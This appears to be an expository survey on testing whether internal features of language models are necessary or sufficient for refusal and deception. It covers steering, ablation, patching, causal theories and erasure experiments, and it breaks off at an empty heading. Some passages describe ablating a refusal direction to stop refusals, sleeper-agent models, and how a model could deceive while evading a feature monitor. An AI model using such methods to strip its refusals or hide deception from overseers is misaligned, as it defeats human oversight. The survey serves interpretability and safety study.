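# Necessity and sufficiency of internal features for safety-relevant behaviour in language models

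## Features inside language models and the behaviours they are said to cause

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. It computes each piece through many layers of arithmetic, and anyone with a copy of the model can record the intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers study activations to learn what they represent and what they do. Their results are often claims about a *feature*, a quantity inside the model that is proposed to represent a concept or cause a behaviour.

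Refusal and deception get particular attention because safety depends on chat models refusing to help with serious harm and not deceiving the people who use them. Claims about the features behind these behaviours can be strong. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models and described one feature in each as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Roughly, removing a necessary feature stops refusal, and adding a sufficient one causes it. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of what a feature is, how researchers edit one, and how they decide that a reply is a refusal or a lie.

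### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from them and adds the result back in. The running vector at each token is the *residual stream*: every layer reads from it and adds to it. Leaving out some normalisation, one layer does this to the vector h at a given token:

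h_mid = h + Attention(h and the vectors at earlier tokens)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

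Layers add to the residual stream, so its content at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. This makes the stream a convenient place to experiment, because a researcher can remove or add one contribution and let the remaining layers run as usual.

### Directions, SAE latents and attention heads

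A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so most researchers now look elsewhere for features. A popular explanation is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by using the same neurons for several concepts. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis.

Researchers most often study a *direction*, a vector r in activation space. If r has length one, the feature's value at a token is the projection h·r, which measures how far the activation h extends along r. This approach assumes that models represent at least some concepts linearly, so that more of the concept means a larger projection. The assumption holds in only some settings, and researchers have found representations that curve or span several dimensions.

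A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, supplies candidates without anyone naming a concept beforehand. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a few active units out of many:

z = ReLU(W_e(h − b_e) + c_e), ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here ĥ is the reconstruction of h, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of z, which keeps most units at zero on any given token. Each unit is an *SAE latent*, with a value z_j and a direction given by the matching column of W_d. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns against assuming that these latents are the concepts the model itself uses. For example, no SAE can reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the training activations.

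Each layer of a language model has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head draws on certain earlier tokens and writes its own vector into the residual stream. Zhao distinguishes components, where computation happens, from features, the variables that activations represent, and a head is a component. But researchers delete heads and copy their outputs in the same kinds of experiments they run on features, and they draw the same kinds of conclusions about necessity and sufficiency, so a head's output belongs among the candidate causes of behaviour.

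All of these are best described as candidates. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature, which is tidy but assumes what the experiments have to establish.

### Computing a direction

The usual method is difference-in-means. Researchers collect activations on prompts that show a property and on prompts that lack it, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded residual stream activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply.

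Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and each group only two prompts:

| Group | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 5) and (6, 7) | (5, 6) |
| Harmless | (1, 3) and (3, 1) | (2, 2) |

The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is r = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful prompts have values 4×0.6 + 5×0.8 = 6.4 and 6×0.6 + 7×0.8 = 9.2, and the harmless ones have values 3.0 and 2.6. The projection separates the groups, and the feature's natural range on these four unedited inputs is 2.6 to 9.2.

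The vector captures whatever differs between the groups, and harmful and harmless instructions differ in topic and in how dangerous they are, as well as in whether the model refuses them. The method yields one vector for every layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues chose one for its effects, picking the vector that worked best on a separate set of prompts, both at preventing refusal when deleted and at causing it when added, with little change to other behaviour.

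### Reading a property is not finding its use

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, adds a constant, and converts the result into a prediction. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but not that later layers use it.

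In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe can detect a property that a network does not need for its task. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences for some of them. Tense could not help those networks with the task, since it never varied. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences from their internal representations with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. For networks whose training data did vary in tense, accuracy was 80 to 83 per cent.

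Much of the information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. When those vectors were random, probe accuracy for tense dropped to between 60 and 63 per cent. These networks were older and far smaller than today's chat models, but the same reasoning applies. A language model learns from an enormous range of text, and its activations hold a great deal of information that it doesn't use in any one reply.

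### Editing activations

To learn whether the model uses a feature, researchers change the feature during a run and watch what happens to the output. The crudest edit is *ablation*, which deletes something. For the output c of a component such as an attention head, zero ablation and mean ablation are

c' = 0 and c' = c̄,

where c̄ is the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mildly prefer the mean, since zero has no special meaning for most activations.

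Deleting a direction means projecting it out of the stream. For a unit vector r,

h' = h − (h·r)r.

In the example, the harmful activation (4, 5) has value 6.4, so the edit subtracts 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.16, −0.12), whose projection on r is zero. None of the four prompts had a value near zero, so even this precise edit puts the model in a state that its ordinary inputs do not produce. This is one of several reasons to interpret ablation results carefully. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) ablate SAE latents by encoding the activation, setting the chosen latents to zero, decoding, and replacing the original activation with the result.

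*Steering* pushes the other way:

h' = h + αr.

The number α sets the strength. With α = 5, the harmless activation (1, 3) becomes (4, 7), and its value rises from 3.0 to 8.0, which is high but still within the natural range. With α = 20, the value would be 23, far beyond anything in the example. Strengths mean little unless the resulting values are compared with the natural range. To induce refusal, Joad and colleagues used α = 100 in Gemma-2-9B and α = 2.5 in Llama-3-8B.

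*Activation patching* replaces part of an activation with the value it took on another input:

c'(x) = c(x*),

where x is the prompt under study and x* the prompt that supplies the replacement. To find where a model stores a landmark's location, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest running it on "The Louvre is in" and saving the activations, then running it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's output with the saved one. If the model now leans towards Paris instead of Rome, that component carried information about the landmark. Ablating the same component might also have damaged the model's grasp that the text is English, or that the sentence is about a place. Both prompts share those facts, so patching leaves them alone.

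The same can be done for a single direction, by exchanging only the projection:

h' = h − (h·r)r + (h*·r)r.

Changing the feature's value in the harmful activation (4, 5) to 3.0, its value in the harmless activation (1, 3), produces (1.96, 2.28). This gives the feature a natural value and leaves the component perpendicular to r unchanged.

Researchers often report patching as a fraction. If m is some measure of the behaviour, such as the model's preference for one token over another, the normalised score is

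(m_patched − m_x) / (m_x* − m_x).

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it reproduced the whole difference. Zhao notes that scores can also fall below 0 or above 1 when the inserted value interacts with the rest of the network in unexpected ways.

### What counts as refusal

A refusal is a reply that withholds the substance of what the user asked for. The request is usually harmful, but Joad and colleagues also study models that refuse because a question is incomplete or beyond their abilities, or that refuse harmless requests by mistake.

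String matching is the simplest way to score refusal, and it is easy to repeat. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared string matching with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. String matching missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones, and agreed with the human labels 77.5 per cent of the time. A language model trained to judge refusals agreed with them 90 per cent of the time, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other.

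This weakness is worse in edited models, because an edit may change the wording of a refusal without changing its substance, or reduce the reply to nonsense that contains no stock phrase. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a safety score, for which a separate model classified each reply as containing harmful content or not. This score measures something different from refusal, since nonsense, for example, is usually harmless without being a refusal.

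A model judge's labels depend on its instructions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it is evasive and has no content, or if it stays on topic but leaves out the harmful specifics. It counts a reply that asks for clarification of a vague but harmless prompt as ambiguous. Another team could reasonably choose different rules and get a different refusal rate from the same replies. Judges can also be less reliable in some languages. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers agreed well with the judge's labels in Hindi but much less in Telugu.

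### What counts as deception

A false statement from a model may reflect missing information rather than a lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticises older honesty benchmarks for failing to distinguish the two. A workable definition counts a statement as deceptive if it contradicts what the model presents as true when it is under no pressure to mislead.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) applies this idea almost literally. It asks the model a neutral question three times, adds two prompts about related details, and credits the model with a belief only if all the answers are consistent. A later statement that contradicts that belief counts as a lie. If the answers are inconsistent, no later statement counts as one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same comparison for flattery. The model answers a science question on its own, then answers it again after a user who claims expertise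 has named a preferred answer. A switch to the user's answer counts as a lie.

In other experiments, the set-up determines the label, so nobody has to judge the reply's tone or intent. In one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of replies labelled honest or lying, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The experimenters know beforehand whether the statement is true. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained probes on this material, giving them the question and the reply but not the system prompt. However, a model that lies in this set-up is also following an instruction, so a feature that tracks the lie may have more to do with following instructions than with deceiving. Other parts of Liars' Bench cover lies under pressure and models that deny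 an established description of themselves.

### Needed, or merely able

Researchers can make good progress on detecting a behaviour without knowing its cause. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. The probe's direction came from simple yes-or-no exchanges about doing something dangerous, with no example of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It still ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99 per cent of the time, and this result did not require showing that the model used that direction.

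Stopping a behaviour is harder than causing it. Suppose that steering along a feature's direction makes a model deceive, but the model can also deceive without that feature. Deleting the direction will then not prevent all deception, and a monitor that watches only this direction will miss some of it. Penalising the feature during training could also teach the model to deceive while keeping the feature's activation low. If the model cannot deceive without the feature, deleting it prevents deception, and any deception will activate the feature that the monitor watches. However, the feature may also be active in honest replies, such as when the model discusses a liar in a novel, and people will soon ignore a monitor that flags those replies.

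## What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean for an internal feature

In logic, C is sufficient for E if E occurs whenever C does, and necessary if E occurs only when C does. Suppose a feature counts as active when its value passes some threshold. Over a given set of prompts, the feature is sufficient for refusal if the model refuses every prompt that activates it, and necessary if it is active on every prompt the model refuses.

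A feature can satisfy both conditions and still have no effect on refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) illustrates this with an example adapted from Bertrand Russell. When factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, workers in London go home. Silencing the hooters would not keep the London workers from leaving, because the time of day causes both events. Similarly, harmful content in a request could activate a feature and cause the refusal through a separate route.

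### Definitions in terms of interventions

The remedy is to define both words by what would happen if someone changed the feature. Let Y(x) be 1 if the model shows the behaviour on prompt x and 0 if it does not. Let Y(x; F←v) be the result when a researcher sets feature F to the value v during the run and lets the later layers respond. Then:

F is necessary on x, compared with the value v′, if Y(x) = 1 and Y(x; F←v′) = 0.

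The value v of F is sufficient on x if Y(x) = 0 and Y(x; F←v) = 1.

If the model picks its tokens at random, both runs must use the same random numbers, or the difference between them may be due to chance. Researchers can test necessity only on prompts where the behaviour occurs, and this kind of sufficiency only on prompts where it doesn't, so passing one test is little evidence that a feature would pass the other.

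Tests of both definitions intervene on only a small part of the network, and the result depends on what the rest is doing. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made the same point about ordinary causes in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), where he called the fixed background of a causal claim its "causal field". If someone asks why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, a dose of radiation may be the answer. But if they ask why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, radiation can't be the answer, since all of them received it.

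The choice of prompts limits what a claim about a model can cover, because patching does not change whatever the two prompts share. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss any component that makes the model answer with a country. A comparison between two harmful requests would similarly miss a feature that responds equally to both, even if refusal depended on it.

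Whether a feature's value is necessary also depends on the alternative it is compared with. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches match. Suppose switch A is at 1 and switches B and C are at −1. Moving B to 0 turns the lamp off, but moving B to 1 leaves it on, because B now matches A. B's position is therefore necessary for the lamp to be on if the alternative is 0, but not if it is 1. For a feature that can take any value, a test that asks only whether some alternative stops the behaviour would be far too easy to pass, because a sufficiently extreme value may stop refusal by reducing the reply to nonsense.

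### Matters of degree

Few features will pass either test on every prompt, so researchers usually report how often they pass. Suppose a model refuses 100 harmful prompts and answers 100 harmless ones. If removing a feature stops 90 of the refusals, the feature was necessary on 90 per cent of the harmful prompts. If raising its value on the harmless prompts causes 40 refusals, the raised value was sufficient on 40 per cent of them. Judea Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency formalise such shares.

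An effect on a single prompt can also vary in size, and a component can contribute the same amount on two prompts but be necessary on only one. Suppose a model refuses whenever its components' contributions to a refusal signal add up to at least 5, and one component contributes 2. On a prompt where the others contribute 4, deleting it lowers the total from 6 to 4 and the model stops refusing. On a prompt where the others contribute 9, deleting it lowers the total from 11 to 9 and the model still refuses.

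Heimersheim and Nanda prefer continuous measures when searching for components, because a yes-or-no measure can miss a substantial contributor that falls below the threshold, or attribute the whole effect to the one that crosses it. They also suggest judging the size of an effect relative to the number of components involved. By that standard, recovering 80 per cent of a model's performance with 1 per cent of its components is more impressive than recovering 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

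### Two small circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda explain patching with two toy circuits that also illustrate the difference between "necessary" and "sufficient". Components A and B are each either on (1) or off (0), and together they determine whether the model refuses. In the AND circuit, the model refuses only if both are on. In the OR circuit, it refuses if either is on.

| A | B | AND circuit | OR circuit |
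|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | refuses | refuses |
| 1 | 0 | answers | refuses |
| 0 | 1 | answers | refuses |
| 0 | 0 | answers | answers |

In the AND circuit, A is necessary because the model never refuses without it, but it isn't sufficient because the model answers when A is on and B is off. In the OR circuit, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B can produce a refusal without it. The same holds for B in each circuit.

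The experiments use two matched prompts, one that turns both components on and one that turns both off. Heimersheim and Nanda call the prompt that shows the behaviour "clean" and the other one "corrupted". *Noising* copies a component's value from the corrupted run into the clean run, which removes the feature's usual contribution. *Denoising* copies the clean value into the corrupted run, which installs that contribution. For a feature of a language model, *removal* and *installation* are plainer names for these two experiments.

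| Experiment | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A from the prompt with both on | refusal stops | refusal continues |
| Install A in the prompt with both off | no refusal | refusal starts |

Setting A to zero has the same effect here as removing it, because A is also zero on the corrupted prompt. A researcher who only removes components, one at a time, will find both parts of the AND circuit but neither part of the OR circuit. If the researcher only installed them instead, they would find both parts of the OR circuit and miss the AND circuit.

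These results depend on a pair of prompts that differ in both components. Suppose instead that B is on in both prompts of an AND circuit, and only A differs. Removing A stops the refusal and installing A causes it, so A passes both tests, although it can't cause refusal without B. The OR circuit gives the same two results if B is off in both prompts, although B could cause refusal on its own. A feature can therefore pass both tests when other components also matter. Passing may show only that the feature is what Mackie called necessary and sufficient "in the circumstances", and closely matched prompts hold many circumstances constant.

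Whether a component is sufficient also depends on its position in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the probability of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts consist of random words, both word vectors, the head and the neuron are all necessary when tested by removal. Installing the neuron's value is enough to restore "Prize", but installing the head's output alone is not.

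The neuron passes the test because its value already contains the result of all the earlier steps. In the extreme case, copying the entire final vector from one prompt to another reproduces the model's next-token prediction exactly but doesn't show how the model reached it. A successful installation is more informative when the feature is small and later layers must still process it to produce the behaviour.

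### A large push, an ordinary value, or the feature alone

Researchers use "sufficient" for at least three different results. The first is that a large enough push along the feature's direction produces the behaviour, as in steering. The second is that the feature's ordinary value produces the behaviour when copied into the model's run on another prompt. The third, called *isolation*, is that the feature produces the behaviour with the rest of the network disabled.

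The results can differ. For example, suppose the refusal signal has a threshold of 5 and component A contributes between 0 and 4 to it on ordinary inputs.

- On a prompt where the other components contribute nothing, pushing A to 10 causes a refusal. Installing its highest ordinary value, 4, does not.
- On a prompt where the others contribute 2, installing 4 brings the total to 6, and the model refuses.
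- If the researcher now disables the others, the total falls back to 4 and the model answers.

A is sufficient under a large push, sufficient at its ordinary value on some prompts, and insufficient alone.

Isolation is sometimes an easier test to pass than installation. For example, if a different component has an ordinary value of 6 and an inhibiting component contributes −3 on the prompt, installation gives a total of 3 and the model doesn't refuse. Isolation deletes the inhibitor along with everything else, so the total is 6 and the model refuses. Researchers have found attention heads that consistently work against the behaviour under study, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that leaving them out can make half of a circuit look like the whole circuit.

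The philosopher Sander Beckers formally defines three grades of sufficiency in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021). A cause is *weakly* sufficient if setting it produces the outcome while every other variable responds as it normally would. It is *directly* sufficient if the outcome follows whatever values all the other variables take. *Strong* sufficiency lies between these two and requires the cause to fix the values of a set of variables that includes the outcome, whatever values the variables outside that set take. Each grade has one version for a single context and another for all contexts.

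For a language model, a context is a prompt. Installing a feature in one prompt tests weak sufficiency in that context alone, so a thousand successful tests on different prompts establish it only for those prompts. Direct sufficiency is the wrong standard for most features, because a feature in an early layer affects the reply only through later layers, and setting those layers to arbitrary values can cancel its effect. Strong sufficiency is closer to what isolation is meant to test, since it allows the feature a route to the output. But strong sufficiency requires the result to hold for every state of everything outside that route, and isolation tests only one such state.

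### Two routes to one refusal

Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. Removing a feature from a model tests in the same way whether the feature causes a behaviour. This test is misleading when two causes are each enough to produce the outcome, which philosophers call *overdetermination*.

Suppose a cooking website runs a chat model with an instruction to refuse anything off topic, and a user asks it how to forge a prescription. One feature represents the request as harmful, another represents it as off topic, and either is enough to produce a refusal. Deleting only one of them changes nothing, because the other still produces the refusal. By the but-for test, neither feature caused the refusal, although deleting both would have prevented it.

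Mackie's alternative starts from a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It wasn't sufficient, since a fire also required flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. But the short-circuit, the material and the missing sprinkler were jointly sufficient, and the other two would not have been enough without it. Mackie calls such a cause an *INUS condition*: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, the outcome occurs exactly when

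(A and X) or Y,

where A is the cause, X stands for whatever must accompany it, and Y for all the other ways of producing the outcome. The AND circuit is the limiting case with no Y, and the OR circuit the limiting case with no X. Most features probably lie somewhere between the two, with some help required and some alternatives available. One attraction of Mackie's formula is that a researcher can have good evidence that A fits it without being able to list everything in X and Y.

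For A to have caused the outcome on a particular occasion, Mackie also requires that A and X were both present and that no alternative in Y was. On the cookery website, each feature is an alternative to the other, so neither counts as the cause. Mackie accepts this result. He says that if two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, people hesitate to say that either one caused the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states his theory without requiring that alternatives be absent, and on that version each feature is a cause.

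The legal scholar Richard Wright designed the NESS test to give this second answer; the usual reference is his *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). The test counts something as a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that actually occurred. The harm feature alone forms a sufficient set for the refusal, and removing it leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient. The harm feature is therefore a cause, and so is the off-topic feature by the same reasoning. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains that Wright called this "weak" necessity, meaning that the condition must be necessary for one set to be sufficient, regardless of what other sufficient sets there are.

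The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of *actual causation*, which revises earlier work with Judea Pearl, is an extended but-for test. It allows a researcher to freeze other variables while changing the candidate cause, but only at the values they actually had. In Halpern's definition, a set of variables with particular values is an actual cause of an outcome if

1. those values and the outcome both occurred,
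2. changing the values would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables frozen at their actual values, and
3. no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

On the cookery website, freezing the off-topic feature at its actual value keeps it on, so changing the harm feature alone does not stop the refusal. Changing both does, so the pair is the cause and each feature is only part of a cause. In the AND circuit, each component is a cause by itself. The definition therefore distinguishes the two circuits, whereas NESS does not.

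The disagreement comes from what "sufficient" means, particularly whether the other route keeps running during the test. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) objects that the NESS test looks formal but never defines a sufficient set. Beckers supplies several definitions and proves that one of them makes the necessary-element idea equivalent to Halpern's definition of causation. The NESS test checks whether the harm feature is enough on its own, without considering the off-topic feature, whereas Halpern's test leaves the off-topic feature switched on.

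Causes can also be graded. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) explains that Hana Chockler and Halpern assign a cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on it. Each component of the AND circuit scores 1. Each feature on the cookery website scores 1/2, and if ten features could each produce the refusal and all were active, each would score 1/10. For a network with a lot of redundancy, this works better than concluding that none of the ten mattered.

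### A cause with a backup

In overdetermination, both routes are active. In *preemption*, one cause produces the outcome and prevents another from doing so. In philosophers' usual example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the breakage, but it fails the but-for test because the bottle would have broken without it.

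Language models contain similar backups. In one well-studied task, a model must complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally supply the name, and when researchers ablate one of them, a backup head that was not supplying it takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest treating the two heads as an OR circuit. An OR circuit describes the result of the ablation well, but preemption is the closer comparison because only one of the two heads supplies the name in the unedited run.

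Halpern's definition matches the intuition that Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the bottle to break. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause. The breakage does not depend on Billy's throw, whichever actual facts we hold fixed. In a network, the corresponding experiment ablates the main head while holding the backup head's output at its value from the unedited run. If the behaviour stops, the main head was producing it.

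Mackie reaches the same verdict with the example of a man who died of a heart attack before his condition could bring on a fatal stroke. The heart attack prevented the stroke, so the alternative route was never complete. The NESS test is harder to apply, because Billy's throw would have been enough to break the bottle and, on a loose reading, forms a sufficient set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright excludes Billy's throw by requiring *causal* sufficiency, meaning the set must actually bring about the effect through a causal law. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* adds that the test applies to each link in a causal chain, and the chain from Billy's throw breaks where his rock fails to hit the bottle.

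| Test | Both components required | Two active routes | Main route with an idle backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| But for | each is a cause | neither is | the main route is not |
| Mackie (1965) | each is a cause | neither is | the main route is |
| NESS, with causal sufficiency | each is a cause | each is | the main route is |
| Halpern | each is a cause | only the pair is | the main route is |

All four tests give the same result when the model requires both components. They give different results when components are redundant, and only the but-for test, which simple ablation applies, fails to detect a main route that has a backup.

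The verdicts also depend on which variables the researcher includes. Without a variable for whose rock hit the bottle, nothing in the causal model distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's, and Halpern's definition treats them as an overdetermined pair. Halpern shows that adding variables can also change the verdict in an overdetermined case. When lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to start a forest fire, only the pair is a cause. But suppose the model also has three variables recording whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone, or both together. If we hold the first two at their actual value, off, and remove the lightning, the third turns off and there is no fire. The lightning is then a cause in its own right, as is the match. Halpern considers this a virtue because adding the variables shows an interest in how the fire came about. Similarly, two teams studying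 a neural network can disagree about whether a feature caused a refusal because one described the network in attention heads and the other in SAE latents.

Showing that something is an actual cause may also require a search through sets of variables to hold fixed, and 20 components already have more than a million subsets. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with an average over randomly sampled sets. This yields a graded score and can take much less computation, though the sample may miss a rare set that reveals the dependence. Their main example is a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Changing only her gender would have led to a failed credit check, and changing only her credit would have made no difference, so both fail the but-for test. Holding fixed the fact that she never failed a check identifies her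 gender as the cause. Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are calculated without holding this unused route fixed, and they assign comparable responsibility to her credit score even though the bank never looked at it.

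## Deleting a feature: when ablation shows necessity

The usual test of necessity is to delete a feature and see whether the behaviour stops. Getting from that experiment to the conclusion that the model needs the feature takes four premises:

1. The edit removed the feature.
2. The edit did no other damage that could have stopped the behaviour.
3. No other part of the model compensated for the loss.
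4. The behaviour stopped, or became rarer.

After deleting a feature, a researcher observes only the change in behaviour. Any conclusion about necessity also depends on assumptions about the edit, and the result determines which assumptions to question. If the behaviour stops, the edit may have broken something else. If it continues, another component may have compensated, and the feature could still be what normally produces the behaviour. Incomplete removal can invalidate the conclusion in either case.

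### Information that survives the deletion

Projecting out a direction always sets the feature's value to zero, but the information the direction represents, such as the fact that a request is harmful, often remains in the layer. Researchers usually want to claim that the model needs this information, and ablation can support that claim only if it removes the information from the layer.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a *refit test* to check whether deleting a direction removes the information it carries: Jiang trains a probe, deletes its direction from the activations, and trains a new probe on what remains. If the information is gone, the new probe should do no better than guessing. Jiang ran the test on small networks that had learnt to track a property of a sequence, such as whether a binary string so far contains an odd number of ones, or how deeply brackets are nested. After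 one direction was deleted, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first probe's in 58 of 60 networks. In some networks Jiang also deleted every direction that the first probe used, and a new probe still recovered the information.

Jiang explains the result with a two-number activation. Suppose a layer stores a property y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number. If later layers also use the first number, the model's performance collapses. If they use the second, its performance doesn't change. The layer still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs y. In the bracket task, deleting the probe's direction reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third, but a refitted probe was as accurate as before.

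Jiang concludes that deleting a single direction is not a necessity test. This is right about the property y but too strong about the direction itself. If later layers read only the first number, the network as it stands does need that number, and someone who only wants to stop the behaviour may not care that a second copy of y exists. But the deletion does not show that the model cannot behave this way without representing y.

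The choice of direction also matters. In the same example, difference-in-means gives a direction that points equally along both numbers, and projecting it out deletes both copies. Jiang's results are for the directions of trained probes and may not hold for directions computed in other ways. Checking this requires training one more probe.

### Deleting directions until nothing is left to read

If one direction is too few, a researcher can keep going. *Iterative nullspace projection* works as follows:

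1. Train a linear probe for the property and scale its direction to length one. Call it w₁.
2. Project it out of the activations and call the result h₁.
3. Train a new probe on h₁, project out its direction w₂, and repeat.
4. Stop when no new linear probe beats chance.

The result is a set of k perpendicular directions. During a run of the model, the researcher deletes them all:

h' = h − (h·w₁)w₁ − … − (h·w_k)w_k.

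For h = (y, y), two rounds leave (0, 0). Real layers need many more, and deleting dozens of directions can harm a network whatever they represent. Jiang therefore compares each deletion with the deletion of a random subspace of the same size, and reports the loss as

(intact accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (intact accuracy − chance),

so that 1 means the network is reduced to guessing.

Single deletions had caused losses of only 0 to 4.9 per cent in networks tracking parity or composing a series of permutations, which had suggested that the networks hardly used the representations that probes could read. Deleting the whole subspace caused losses of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces caused losses of at most 0.04. Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity. With the subspace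 deleted, they lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, respectively, compared with less than 0.03 for random subspaces.

These tasks are formal languages and bracket counting, which are far from refusal or deception. The erasure in the pretrained models was also incomplete, since only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions. Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds, reasoning that complete erasure would increase them. But as in the (y, y) example, if a probe can still read the property, a large loss shows only that the model needs the deleted directions, not that it needs the property.

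One of the small networks gave a much clearer result. After erasure removed 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4 per cent, where guessing gives 50, but the network still solved the parity task. It evidently did not need a linear representation of parity at that layer. It may have had a nonlinear one, which this method neither detects nor removes.

### Amnesic probing

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues combined erasure with a test of the model's behaviour and called the method *amnesic probing*. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated some of the experiments on BERT, an older language model, to test whether it uses grammatical information, such as whether a word is a subject or an object. They confirmed that a probe could read this information, then erased it and measured how well BERT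 still predicted words. As controls, they deleted the same number of random directions and, separately, gave the erased labels back to see whether performance recovered.

They also compared nullspace projection with two gentler methods. *Mean projection* computes a difference-in-means direction between each class and all the rest. LEACE computes the erasure from a formula that guarantees no linear probe can recover the property. The intact model predicted 94.1 per cent of words correctly.

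| Erasure method | Directions deleted | Accuracy without the grammatical labels | Accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

The fall from 94 to 9 per cent is no evidence that BERT depends on grammar, since deleting 779 random directions reduced accuracy even more. The gentler methods have a smaller effect, which the random control does not explain. BERT uses the grammatical labels, but it predicts most words correctly without them. How much it depends on them is less certain, because mean projection reduced accuracy about twice as much as LEACE did, although probes did equally badly after both.

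Restoring the labels brought accuracy to 87 per cent after nullspace projection and to about 97 per cent after the other two methods. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take this as a sign that nullspace projection had also destroyed other information. The comparison between methods is fair, but 97 per cent is higher than the intact model's score, so the correct labels probably supplied information that BERT's own activations lacked. Such a recovery can overstate how much of the accuracy loss came from erasing the property.

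The effect of deleting a feature also depends on the layer. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method, found that erasing parts of speech from BERT had its largest effect in layer 11, although probes read them best in earlier layers. Jiang found the reverse in the pretrained models that tracked brackets, where deleting the probe's direction did the most harm several layers before the probe was most accurate. Neither study supports the assumption that deletion matters most in the layer with the best probe.

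### What replaces the deleted value

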